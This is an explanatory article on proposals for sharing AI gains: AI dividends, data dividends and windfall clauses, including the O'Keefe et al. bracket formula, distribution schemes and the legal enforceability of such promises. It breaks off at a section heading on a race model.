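# AI dividends, data dividends and windfall clauses: how the gains from AI could be shared, and what that means for workers and data rights

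## What are AI dividends, data dividends and windfall clauses?

AI dividends, data dividends and windfall clauses are proposals for sharing part of the money companies make from artificial intelligence with people who do not own those companies. An AI dividend is a regular payment to members of a public, such as a country's residents, funded by AI companies' profits or shares, or by the use of AI. A data dividend is a payment to people, individually or as a group, because their data helped a company earn money. A windfall clause is an AI firm's binding promise to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large.

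Politicians use these terms loosely. In 2026, "AI dividend" could mean a yearly payment from a permanent public shareholding or an emergency payment that would start only if jobs disappeared. A better way to sort the proposals than by name is to ask where the money comes from, what triggers payment, who gets it, and on what grounds they can claim it.

### Where the money comes from and what releases it

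A windfall clause draws on profits. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose that AI firms sign a contract with a separate body, the distributor, which would receive the money and pass it on. Serious obligations would begin once a firm's annual profits reached about 1% of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. They found no firm in history that had earned that much.

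Bernie Sanders, a US senator from Vermont, has introduced a bill that would put half the stock of the largest American AI companies into a public wealth fund, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A public wealth fund is a publicly owned pool of investments whose returns go to citizens or public services. The bill would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Payments would go out every year, whether or not AI had harmed anyone.

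In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress in 2026, proposes funding an AI dividend from several sources. One is a token tax, a tax on AI use measured in tokens, the pieces of text or other data that a model reads and produces. The government would also take warrants in AI companies. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now, and it is worth something only if the share price rises above that level. Bores would also change the tax code, because companies can write off spending on AI but pay extra taxes when they hire. Payments would not start until the economy shows a sustained fall in labour force participation, squeezed wages in the affected sectors, or a rapid rise in AI-driven productivity without matching job growth.

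Data dividends rest on fees from companies that use people's data, and the use itself creates the debt.

### Shares, rent and the labour share in numbers

Suppose a company adds $100 million of value in a year, meaning its sales minus what it buys from other businesses. It pays its workers $60 million in wages and benefits and keeps $40 million as profit. The labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, is 60%. The company's ownership is divided into a million equal shares, and it pays out half its profit to shareholders, so each share earns a dividend of $20. A public fund with a 10% equity stake (100,000 shares) receives $2 million, enough to give a million residents $2 each.

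Now the company starts using AI. Value added rises to $140 million, pay to $63 million and profit to $77 million. The workers earn more than before, but the labour share falls to 45%. The dividend rises to $38.50 a share and each resident's cheque to $3.85. If the company kept all its profit to build data centres, there would be no dividend, and the fund could pay residents only by selling shares or drawing on other money.

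Economic rent is income above what was needed to get the work or investment done. If investors would have backed this company for a profit of $17 million a year, the other $60 million is rent. A tax that took half the rent would raise $30 million, or $30 per resident, and leave investors with $47 million, still far more than they needed. In principle, then, taxing rent doesn't discourage work or investment. But no tax office can observe the $17 million that investors needed. For a risky venture, that amount must also cover the money investors lost on similar ventures that failed, so part of what looks like rent in a successful AI company may be compensation for risk.

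Whether AI moves income from pay to profit depends on how easily machines can replace people, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, if this elasticity is below 1, human labour complements automated labour and wages rise as automation spreads. If it is above 1, the economy can switch away from human work and the wage share falls.

### Three grounds for a claim

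One argument for a dividend is that people's writing, pictures and clicks went into AI, so companies should pay for them as they pay for electricity or chips. *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center* (Knight, 2026) quotes Talarico, then running for the US Senate: if companies use "our collective intellectual property, then we want our royalty checks." This argument implies paying people according to what each supplied. A prolific writer would get more than someone who never went online, and a foreigner would have the same claim as a citizen. A company would owe this money even if nobody lost a job or the company itself lost money, since suppliers expect payment in bad years too. The obvious difficulty is setting the price. In Marketplace's *California’s governor wants to pay residents a data dividend*, the journalist Owen Thomas argued that one person's data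 might be worth little, because companies make their money by combining it with much other data, including what advertisers bring.

Payments can also be justified as insurance. In Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), Bores compared the plan to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. O'Keefe and colleagues write of "unemployability insurance" for workers who lose their jobs to rapid automation through no fault of their own. On this reasoning, the money should go to people who suffer displacement, the loss of jobs or pay because machines do the work, and only for as long as the loss lasts. Bores's plan departs from this reasoning because its triggers track harm to workers across the whole economy, but its payments go to "Americans", with no stated limit to those who lost work. There is a practical case for leaving out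 that limit, since it is hard to prove that a particular person lost a job because of AI and not because of a weak economy or a bad manager.

Sanders relies mainly on public ownership of economic rent, the gain above a normal return. He argues that AI rests on knowledge that belongs to everybody, so the rent from it does too. *The AI Pledge for Humanity*, a public pledge with more than 1,000 signatories, calls this a "common inheritance" and derives from it an unconditional income for all. Public ownership in this sense need not involve holding shares. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, argue that a tax is the best way to secure the public's standing as "co-owner" of AI. Under the ownership argument, all owners get equal payments, regardless of income or employment. Sanders traces AI to the "collective knowledge of humanity" but would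 pay everyone in America, and the argument gives no reason to stop at a border. Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* raises international inequality as an open problem for such schemes. The argument also applies to medicine and steelmaking, which rest on common knowledge too, so to single out AI a defender has to add that its rents are, or soon will be, unusually large.

Campaigners tend to combine these grounds. Sanders told a press conference that every tweet and every email is part of AI, Broadband Breakfast reported, which is an argument about inputs. Bores writes that AI wealth comes from "our data, our ideas, our work" and then designs an insurance scheme. Combining the grounds may win more supporters, but it hides disagreements over who should get the money. For example, a translator in Manila whose published work trained AI models, and who has since lost clients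 to them, would receive money under payment for inputs or a worldwide insurance scheme, but nothing from Sanders's fund. An American retiree who has never published or posted anything online would get a full share from that fund but have little or no claim on either of the other grounds.

### From Alaska to the proposals of 2026

The ownership argument is much older than AI. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Thomas Paine argued that landowners owed everyone else rent for taking what had been common, and that a national fund should pay it out as a lump sum to each person at 21. The usual modern model is Alaska, which has paid its residents a dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. Sanders's office cites Alaska and Norway as precedents. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Alaska owned the oil under its land before companies pumped it, whereas a government that wants a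 share of an AI company must tax, buy or negotiate to get it. Cameron (2026) also objects, in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, that Silicon Valley companies are very different from the industries that usually fund sovereign wealth funds.

The case for paying people for data owes most to Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality. His book *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) proposed small payments to people whenever their data contributed to something of value. He often used the example of machine translation, which depends on text that human translators wrote. Glen Weyl, a researcher at Microsoft, later argued that internet users were becoming unpaid "data laborers". In February 2019, Governor Gavin Newsom of California called on technology companies to pay the state's residents a data dividend. Thomas responded in the Marketplace interview that taxes already exist to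 recover unfair profits. Many later AI dividends rely on taxes, even when their sponsors still talk about data.

The idea of a windfall clause comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a firm might pay its shareholders as usual up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and share anything beyond that among all of humanity. The Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, developed the idea, and O'Keefe and colleagues published its report in 2020, according to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. Critics soon called for earlier intervention. Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* argues that sharing money after it is earned leaves in place the forces that keep producing inequality.

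The proposals multiplied in 2026. In April, OpenAI called for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, as Gardels describes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The company did not settle how to finance the fund, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had elsewhere suggested a yearly tax of 2.5% of large companies' market value, payable in shares. Bores launched the AI Dividend in April too, and Sanders introduced his bill in June, while President Trump was exploring voluntary government stakes in AI companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* offers a framework for sharing AI's financial benefits broadly. In Britain, the member of parliament Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

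South Korea already has a tax windfall from AI companies' demand for chips. Yi (2026), in *Government eyes new fund to invest tax windfall from AI-driven chip boom*, reported in July that the government planned to invest it through a new fund. In early December the chairman of the ruling party suggested paying a "K-Bonus" to the whole population. Kim (2026), in *Chip boom, shrinking incomes*, reports an estimate of 150,000 won (about $114) per person. Rhie Sang-min, a fiscal researcher, replied that the fund's rules let the government adjust existing programmes by up to 20% but not start a new one, so parliament would first have to approve a supplementary budget.

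| Proposal | Source of money | Trigger | Who gets it | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom's data dividend (2019) | Technology companies that profit from data | Use of personal data | Californians | Payment for an input |
| Windfall clause (2020 report) | Profits of firms that sign | Profits near or above 1% of GWP | People worldwide, through a distributor | Insurance and reducing inequality |
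| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund (2026) | Left open | None stated | Every citizen | A stake in growth |
| Bores's AI Dividend (2026) | Token tax, warrants, tax reform | Signs of harm to jobs or wages | Americans, plus training and AI oversight | Insurance |
| Sanders's fund (2026) | Half the stock of large AI companies | Company size, then yearly | Everyone in America | Public ownership |
| K-Bonus (2026) | Tax revenue from the chip boom | Excess revenue and a vote in parliament | The whole population | Sharing a boom that has bypassed households |

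### Why the question is live

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is the total that people and companies earn from production in the country. 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half of it. Pay has not necessarily fallen; as in the example of the company above, profits have grown faster. In an economy of about $33 trillion, one percentage point is $330 billion a year. Sanders's $7 trillion fund, the most ambitious American proposal of 2026, would at first distribute about the same amount, since a 5% payout would be $350 billion.

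*A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which uses a different measure, put the labour share at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9% in early 2000. AI cannot explain most of that decline. In a speech summarised in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the fall to 2001, which is two decades before today's AI models. Economists disagree over how much to blame weaker bargaining power, automation in general, or changes in how businesses record income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026).

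Companies that use AI report little effect on their results. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said their organisations used AI regularly in at least one function, but only 44% were scaling it across the business. Just 37% saw any effect on operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, and about 6% credited AI with a significant effect of at least 5% of profit. The share of respondents who reported AI-related job cuts was about half the share who had predicted them the year before, but the share expecting cuts in the coming year still rose to 39%.

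The survey is good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the ordinary company. It is weaker evidence about the firms the proposals target, which sell AI or the chips it runs on. South Korea's tax receipts show that a supplier can boom while most of the eventual users see no gain in profit, though that boom would be hard to sustain if the users never profited. For an insurance scheme, modest effects mean that no payment is due yet. Bores thinks this is the time to act, because demanding a stake gets much harder once companies have captured the value. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly argue that firms and governments will bargain more sensibly over a windfall clause before anyone has made the fortune it covers.

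## How would a windfall clause decide what a firm owes and who is paid?

A windfall clause covers profits that a firm has not yet made, so the firm and its counterparty need a formula that will still make sense decades later. O'Keefe and colleagues sketched one in their 2020 report as a proof of concept, and they expect a final version to differ.

The signatory is a firm that builds or uses AI capable of earning a windfall, or is trying to, and it makes its promise to the distributor. The windfall threshold of 1% of GWP applies to the whole corporate group's yearly profits before income tax. In a shorter paper on the proposal, O'Keefe and colleagues instead define a windfall by its cause, as profits that a firm could not earn without transformative breakthroughs in AI. That definition fits the moral argument better, but lawyers could dispute for years how much of a company's income came from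 AI and how much from advertising or cloud storage. The size of profits is easier to check, though a signatory that made the same profits by selling oil would owe the same amount.

### Rates that rise with profits

The formula works like income tax brackets. A signatory owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product (GWP). It owes 1% of the profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above 10%.

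Suppose a signatory's profits equal 2% of GWP. It pays nothing on the first 0.1%. On the next 0.9% it pays 1%, which comes to 0.009% of GWP, and on the remaining 1% it pays 20%, which comes to 0.2%. The total is 0.209% of GWP, or about 10% of the firm's profits.

O'Keefe and colleagues also work through an example in dollars, set in 2060. They use an OECD forecast that GWP will be $268 trillion that year, in 2010 prices. A firm that earned $5 trillion that year would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the last $2.3 trillion. The total, $488 billion, is more than Americans gave to charity in 2018.

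The formula is designed to be transparent, so that outsiders can check a firm's payment and a court has clear terms to enforce. It should adjust to the size of the world economy, because a profit that looks huge today might be ordinary after decades of AI-driven growth. It should also raise enough money to matter, which is why it includes rates of 20% and 50%. Finally, it should require small payments well before a windfall, so that the firm and the distributor can practise while little is at stake. A firm that has paid for years will also struggle to argue that it never meant to make a binding promise.

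A firm should also always gain by earning more. A flat charge would not guarantee this. If a clause took 10% of all profits as soon as they reached 1% of GWP, a firm just below the line would lose a tenth of its profits by earning one more dollar, so its managers would have good reason to spend that dollar rather than keep it as profit. With brackets, the firm would owe only 20 cents of the extra dollar.

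The last aim is to keep signatories competitive by leaving them enough money to reinvest and keep up with rivals that never signed. This conflicts with the aim of raising enough money. O'Keefe and colleagues defend their rates by comparing them with payments firms already make. A typical Fortune 500 company gives about 1% to charity, and the top rate of 20% is just under the US corporate tax rate of 21%. But firms would owe the windfall payments on top of tax, so a US firm in the 20% bracket that could not deduct them would lose 41 cents of each extra dollar.

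### What firms would owe today

In April, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projected GWP of $126.3 trillion for 2026. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the IMF's October forecasts, puts it at $128 trillion. At that level, payments would begin at yearly profits of $128 billion, and the 20% rate would apply from $1.28 trillion.

| Yearly profit before tax | Share of GWP | Amount owed | Share of profit owed |
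|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.08% | Nothing | 0% |
| $200 billion | 0.16% | $0.72 billion | 0.4% |
| $500 billion | 0.39% | $3.7 billion | 0.7% |
| $1.28 trillion | 1% | $11.5 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.56 trillion | 2% | $268 billion | 10.5% |
| $12.8 trillion | 10% | $2.3 trillion | 18.1% |

Alphabet, which owns Google, and the chipmakers Nvidia, Samsung and SK Hynix would each owe 1% of any pre-tax profit above $128 billion in a year. If each of the four earned $300 billion, they would owe $6.9 billion in total, about 83 cents for each of the world's 8.3 billion people. The clause is close to useless for sharing the profits of an ordinary boom, and O'Keefe and colleagues don't present it as a way to do that.

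Based on 2018 profits, only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, would have left the 0% bracket. Its profits of about $111 billion were 0.129% of that year's gross world product (GWP) of $85.8 trillion, so it would have owed roughly $250 million. Apple, with profits of $59.5 billion, would have owed nothing. Both figures are after tax. The clause measures pre-tax profits, which would have been higher for both companies but still far below a windfall.

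The contract also has to say how to measure GWP. These figures use market exchange rates to convert each country's output into dollars. Economists often use purchasing power parity instead, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, and on that basis the IMF projects world output of $222.8 trillion for 2026. Payments would then start at $223 billion, and a firm earning $200 billion would owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the contract name a body such as the World Bank to supply the number, but this prevents disputes only if the contract also names the measure.

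A bigger weakness is that the formula applies to each firm separately. If one firm earned 9% of GWP, it would owe about 1.6% of GWP, or $2.1 trillion at today's size. If ten firms each earned 0.9%, the same total profit would produce only about $100 billion, because none of them would reach the 20% bracket. Yet the public might face as much job loss and inequality in either case. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause for a world in which AI becomes a monopoly or close to it, and they say economists are far from agreeing that this will happen. Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, an essay for the Windfall Trust, expects the gains to be spread across AI labs, cloud providers, chipmakers and companies that quietly automate their own work. If she is right, a lower threshold or a combined one for the whole industry would raise more than a higher top rate.

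The high threshold makes signing cheap under the assumptions O'Keefe and colleagues made in 2020. They imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing that $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. They discount future payments by 10% a year, since investors value distant money less. The promise then costs the firm about $649 million in 2010 dollars. By comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $447 million in cash. But the result depends heavily on the date and the odds. If the same yearly payments started in ten years and the firm had a 10% chance of owing them, the promise would cost about $170 billion. A firm that believes its own optimistic forecasts about AI should therefore find the clause expensive.

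### Other ways to set the obligation

Profit is hard to measure. A company that spends its revenue on research and ever larger training runs may report little profit for years while becoming one of the most valuable businesses in the world. Yelizarova calls profits "pliable" because firms can shift, hide or reinvest them, and judges the original clause "likely insufficient" for this reason. O'Keefe and colleagues had left the accounting rules for later work, but warned that a clause shouldn't punish prudent reinvestment.

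A clause could instead base payments on market capitalisation, the total value of a company's shares. Managers have many ways to shrink a year's profit but can't easily push down the share price without angering shareholders. But a company could owe billions in a year when it made no money, and would have to borrow or sell shares to pay. It could also owe money because enthusiastic investors had bid up its shares before AI had produced any gains to share.

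A firm could instead pay in shares. Suppose a company with 900 million shares promises to create 100 million more for a nonprofit if its profits or market value pass a set level. The nonprofit would then own 10% of the company, and everyone else's stake would shrink by a tenth. The company could also give the nonprofit contingent convertible bonds in advance, which are loans that turn into shares when a stated event occurs, in this case a windfall.

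Paying in shares mainly helps a company raise capital. If two AI companies are racing and only one has promised away part of its profits, investors may prefer the other, which could then win. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a signatory that pays in ordinary shares could still attract new investors by selling them preferred shares, which have first claim on the profits. But the more preferred shares it sells, the less is left for the nonprofit that holds the ordinary shares. Giving the nonprofit a controlling stake could also bring the deal under the rules on company sales in Delaware, where many large American corporations are registered. They therefore propose a minority stake or non-voting shares, which would give the public money from the company but little or no say in what it does with its AI.

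Another variant caps what investors can earn. An investor who put in $10 million under a cap of 100 times the investment could receive up to $1 billion, and any further dividends on those shares would go to the distributor. OpenAI adopted such a cap for its first investors in 2019. A cap targets the small group of people whom a windfall would make extremely rich, which a charge on the whole company does not. However, shareholders who reach the cap gain nothing from further dividends, so they may stop caring whether the company pays any.

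O'Keefe and colleagues also consider asking less of firms that are more likely to succeed. A company with a 10% chance of a windfall has more to lose by signing than one with a 0.1% chance, so equal terms will mostly attract firms that are unlikely to earn one. Lower rates might persuade the leading firms to sign, but the firms most likely to owe money would then pay the lowest rates.

All of these versions charge the companies that make or sell AI. Yelizarova suggests charging some of their customers instead. AI providers could require any large company that automates away much of its workforce to pay into a global fund as a condition of using their most advanced systems. This would reach profits that the original clause misses, but a provider that dropped the condition could win customers from those that kept it. Yelizarova concedes that the idea rests on a "fragile foundation" of willingness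 to coordinate and comply.

### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues judge distribution schemes by four criteria: effectiveness, accountability, legitimacy and the support of the firms that pay. An effective scheme does as much good as possible with each dollar or, on a narrower view, repairs the harms that AI causes. Accountability means protection against corruption and favouritism, for example by requiring two people to approve each payment. Legitimacy requires giving the intended beneficiaries some voice in how the money is used, perhaps through the right to elect some of the managers or to sue them. Firms must also find the scheme attractive enough to sign, so it might offer them public recognition or some influence over spending.

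An appendix to the report sketches three systems, each of which falls short on at least one of these criteria. The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would have experts in fields such as public health and economics grant the money to the most cost-effective projects anywhere in the world. To limit corruption, the fund could bar managers from approving grants that mainly benefit their own country, keep votes anonymous and cap what any one country receives. It could also let an outside group sue managers who stray from the fund's purpose. This is probably the most effective design and the least democratic, since a few dozen specialists might control hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

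Under the Windfall Trust, every living person, or perhaps every adult, would be an equal beneficiary of a legal trust. The trustees could pay the money out or invest it for people not yet born, and beneficiaries could hold them to account in court. To guard against seizure by a government, the clause could set up several trusts in different countries and cut off any that were seized. The trust could also buy the successful firm, which would return some of the money to its investors.

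The third sketch, the AI for Good Fund, would spend the windfall on using AI against poverty, disease and environmental damage, following the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. An oversight body, with seats for governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives, would finance separate teams for areas such as health and infrastructure. Agreed international goals give the fund some legitimacy, but nobody would have a personal claim to any money. The fund might also buy services from the firm that paid for it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest avoiding the bad publicity of such purchases by letting the firm donate the services and deduct their value from what it owes. This is economically equivalent and could lead to disputes over what the services were worth.

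Even when the windfall is enormous, the choice between equal payments and payments by need makes a large difference. The signatory earning 2% of GWP would owe about $268 billion at today's GWP. Shared equally among everyone alive, that is $32 a year each. Shared among the poorest tenth, it is about $320 each, or nearly 90 cents a day, a large addition for someone living on $3 a day. Health projects might do more good than cash. O'Keefe and colleagues cite GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which rated cash transfers as very effective but malaria prevention and deworming as even more effective. They conclude that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, could be part of the plan but shouldn't be all of it, because it does little for public goods and is poorly targeted at the people AI harms.

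Equal payments are simple, hard to corrupt and easy to justify to recipients. Yelizarova tries to combine them with payment by need. She proposes a global income floor that would start in the poorest communities, then rise and spread to others as money came in. She describes the payments as something people are owed and rejects the word "charity".

The designers must decide whether people can sell whatever they receive. Yelizarova recalls that Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies after the fall of the Soviet Union, and many who needed cash sold them cheaply to brokers. She says Czechoslovakia did better because it explained the scheme to the public and had a steadier economy. That view is generous, since insiders later stripped the assets of a number of privatised Czech companies. A claim that nobody can sell, such as a place among a trust's beneficiaries, prevents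 the kind of cheap sales seen in Russia.

### Worldwide or national payments

O'Keefe and colleagues treat worldwide distribution as the sensible default, though they admit that politics may prevent it. The firms that could earn a windfall are concentrated in a few rich countries, so a tax spent at home would mostly redistribute money within the richest part of the world. Besides missing out on the gains, poorer countries may also lose a way to grow, since many have hoped to attract manufacturers with cheap labour, and that will be harder if machines become cheaper than workers. Yelizarova cites an estimate by the consulting firm PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030, with only $1.7 trillion of it reaching the Global South outside China.

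A worldwide scheme needs a rule for dividing the money, and equal shares for each country would give people very unequal amounts. If the $268 billion were split equally among the 193 members of the United Nations, each would get about $1.4 billion. That is around $139,000 for each of Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people and less than a dollar for each person in India. Dividing by population would avoid this, while dividing by need would send nearly everything to poor countries. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that people elsewhere would object to getting nothing. As a compromise, they suggest spending a fixed yearly amount on projects in every country, possibly in proportion to population, even if the money would do more good elsewhere.

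National governments have a stronger democratic claim to decide how to spend such sums, and they can compel payment. But the public funds that politicians proposed in 2026 would pay only a country's own residents or citizens. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a private contract can't override a tax. They tentatively propose that a fair global tax should replace the clause but a badly designed national tax should not, and that an independent international body should decide which taxes qualify. Governments are unlikely to welcome that body's judgment of taxes they have just passed. A voluntary clause's clearest advantage over a tax is probably that it can promise money to foreigners without voters' approval.

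### The Windfall Trust as an organisation

A real organisation now has the same name as the second sketch, but so far it works on policy and does not pay out a windfall. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, started it as a project. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes plans for a fund in which everyone born on earth would hold a share, and payments would start among the most economically vulnerable. The institute was researching the fund's legal structure, investment rules and payment formula, and in late 2024 it was turning the project into a separate nonprofit.

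*Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Windfall Trust as a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments for AI's economic effects. Brown is its founder and chief executive. The trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents possible responses, from help with sudden job losses to plans for an economy that needs little human labour. IFOW's *Windfall Policy Atlas* lists retraining and Universal Basic Capital, which would give people assets instead of only income, among the entries. The trust also publishes a fortnightly newsletter on AI economics, which includes *Brief #14*, and plans to help countries write their own preparedness plans.

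In July 2026 it held a two-day workshop in Washington with Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that the 46 participants came from AI labs, unions, civil society and international organisations. They considered two versions of 2030, one with gradual disruption and one in which jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, and looked for policies worth starting now in either case. In the American discussions, taxes on AI wealth drew support, but participants did not agree on which tax to use, and some resisted government stakes in AI companies. Participants in the global discussions favoured open-source models trained on local data and were wary of paying for reforms with loans to countries already deep in debt.

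A global dividend is not among the proposals that Partnership on AI lists as drawing more support. A vote among 46 invited people is weak evidence of wider public opinion, but this was a sympathetic audience. Many of them also doubted that the measures they had discussed would be enough in the faster future. The windfall idea still has backers with money to test it. OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* lists "windfall or excess-returns mechanisms" among the proposals worth studying and piloting.

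## Would AI firms keep a promise to give away windfall profits?

Signing a windfall clause costs a firm little at first, but keeping the promise would be very expensive if the windfall came. The benefits of signing would begin at once, since customers might think better of the firm and researchers might prefer to work there. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. AI labs are unlikely to save nearly that much, because they offer enormous pay packages to compete for a small number of researchers.

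Signing might also reduce the risk that a government seizes a firm's assets or taxes it heavily. The mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made so much from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that it began to fear nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government between $22 million and $109 million, in 2015 money, for social welfare. The governor turned the offer down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

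### Whether directors may sign

Directors must act in the company's interest, so a shareholder might sue them for promising to give away billions. Delaware courts apply the business judgment rule, which defers to managers even when a decision's benefit is uncertain or hard to measure. Gifts must still be "reasonable", and judges use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A windfall clause would require a firm with very large profits to give more than that.

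O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the promise to stock options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. A salary of that size would have been absurd, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

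The argument is persuasive for a firm with a remote chance of a windfall. It gets weaker as the chance rises, because the expected cost of the promise rises too. Directors would therefore find the promise hardest to defend at the firms where it would be most valuable.

Once a firm has signed, American courts would probably treat the promise as binding. They tend to enforce pledges to charities, especially if the charity has acted on them, and a distributor that took on duties in return would have an ordinary contract. If a shareholder later sued to block the payments, a Delaware court would have to cancel an innocent party's rights, which courts very rarely do. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis by a law student who shelved the project in 2023, concludes that signing would not breach directors' duties under English law, but it leaves much more doubt about whether anyone could enforce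 the contract.

### Escaping the bill

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that a firm facing a vast bill would spend almost as much to avoid paying it. At today's gross world product (GWP), a firm that earned $11 trillion in a year would owe nearly $2 trillion under the 2020 formula, so it would gain by spending $1 trillion on lawyers if they got it out of paying. The people drafting the contract have to work on a tiny budget, before there is any windfall. If they spent $10 million protecting a claim on a $10 trillion windfall, the firm could outspend them a million to one. Leike could find no court case nearly that lopsided. In the "McLibel" case, two campaigners with about £30,000 faced McDonald's, which reportedly spent several million dollars, and even that ratio was below a thousand to one.

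One reply is that after a firm has hired the best lawyers and searched all the evidence, another billion dollars adds little, and the result depends on the contract, the facts and the judge. This is reasonable for court cases, but a firm with trillions could also lobby for a law that cancels the debt. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a signatory might become powerful enough to undermine enforcement. They suggest that the contract require the firm to pay the distributor's legal fees and give the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court.

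The clause is also meant to close the most obvious loopholes. It covers the whole corporate group, so moving profits between subsidiaries would not help a firm avoid it. Paying the windfall out as dividends first would be illegal, because a company must account for its debts before it pays shareholders.

A signatory might instead sell its AI to a company that never signed. Suppose the AI is worth $3 trillion and the clause would take two-thirds of that. The sale price would count as profit, so the clause would take two-thirds of it too, and shareholders would lose by accepting less than $3 trillion. But this assumes everybody knows what the AI is worth. A controlling shareholder who privately expected a breakthrough could have the firm sell the relevant business early in exchange for shares in the buyer. The firm could then pass those shares to its investors, who would own part of the windfall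 through a company that owed nothing under the clause. To undo the sale, the distributor might have to prove what the business had been worth and that the buyer had acted in bad faith.

A firm could also break the contract. Lawyers call this "efficient breach" when paying damages costs less than keeping the contract. Suppose a firm expects to owe $200 billion. If it breaks the contract, it will spend $5 billion on lawyers and have a 40% chance of having to pay the full amount. Its expected cost is then $85 billion, which is $115 billion less than it would pay by keeping the contract.

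The promise is hardest to enforce before the windfall arrives. Once the profits appear in a firm's accounts, the debt is a known sum. Before then, a court must estimate what the distributor has lost, and English courts award nothing for losses they regard as "remote speculation". A judge might well regard a future claim on more than 1% of the world's output that way. Instead of awarding damages, the court could order the firm to keep its promise, but English courts do this only in some circumstances, and not where it would force the firm to break a contract with a third party that acted in good faith.

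Better drafting would help with some of this:

| Contract term | Purpose | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A panel of experts sets damages | Keeps the estimate away from judges who find a windfall fanciful | The firm will want sceptics on the panel |
| Both sides state that a windfall is a realistic prospect | Stops the firm from denying it in court | A court may strike the term out as a penalty |
| The distributor gives something in return | Makes an order to perform possible | A court may still think damages are enough |
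| The firm pays in a unique class of shares | Makes an order to perform more likely, since money can't replace them | Shareholders may have to approve the new class |
| The firm gives notice before transferring its AI | Gives the distributor time to seek an injunction | The firm may transfer the AI secretly |

*England & Wales & Windfalls* also recommends that the contract state its purpose at the start and list specific forbidden acts, because English courts interpret general duties of good faith narrowly. It warns that if many AI companies signed and advertised that they had, the UK regulator might see a coordinated restraint on competition, which would make the agreements void and expose the firms to fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The paper considers this unlikely but advises signatories not to publicise the clause loudly. Following this advice would lose a firm much of the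 goodwill that made signing worthwhile.

### What investors and executives would do

Investors may prefer a company that has not promised away its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that extreme profits are so unlikely that they make up little of a firm's present value. That was easier to believe in 2020 than it is today, when people who buy shares in a leading AI company may be betting on those profits. The best available solution is still for the company to pay what it pledged in shares that rank behind those of new investors. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it would unavoidably create bad incentives.

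Executives have the opposite incentive if they can steer the donations. In an ordinary public company, most of the profit belongs to a broad group of shareholders, including pension funds. Under a badly written clause, a chief executive who owned 3% of the shares might direct half of any profit above the highest threshold. The executive could not spend the money on personal luxuries but could give it to political causes, and Delaware courts have tolerated managers' gifts to their favourite charities. Rival executives would then have more reason to race, because if they lost, a competitor would spend trillions on things they oppose.

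An independent distributor with beneficiaries fixed in advance would largely answer this objection. All three distribution systems that O'Keefe and colleagues sketch keep the money out of the firm's direct control. This arrangement would work best if every signatory named the same beneficiaries, because no firm would then have to fear a rival's choice of causes.

### A model of the race

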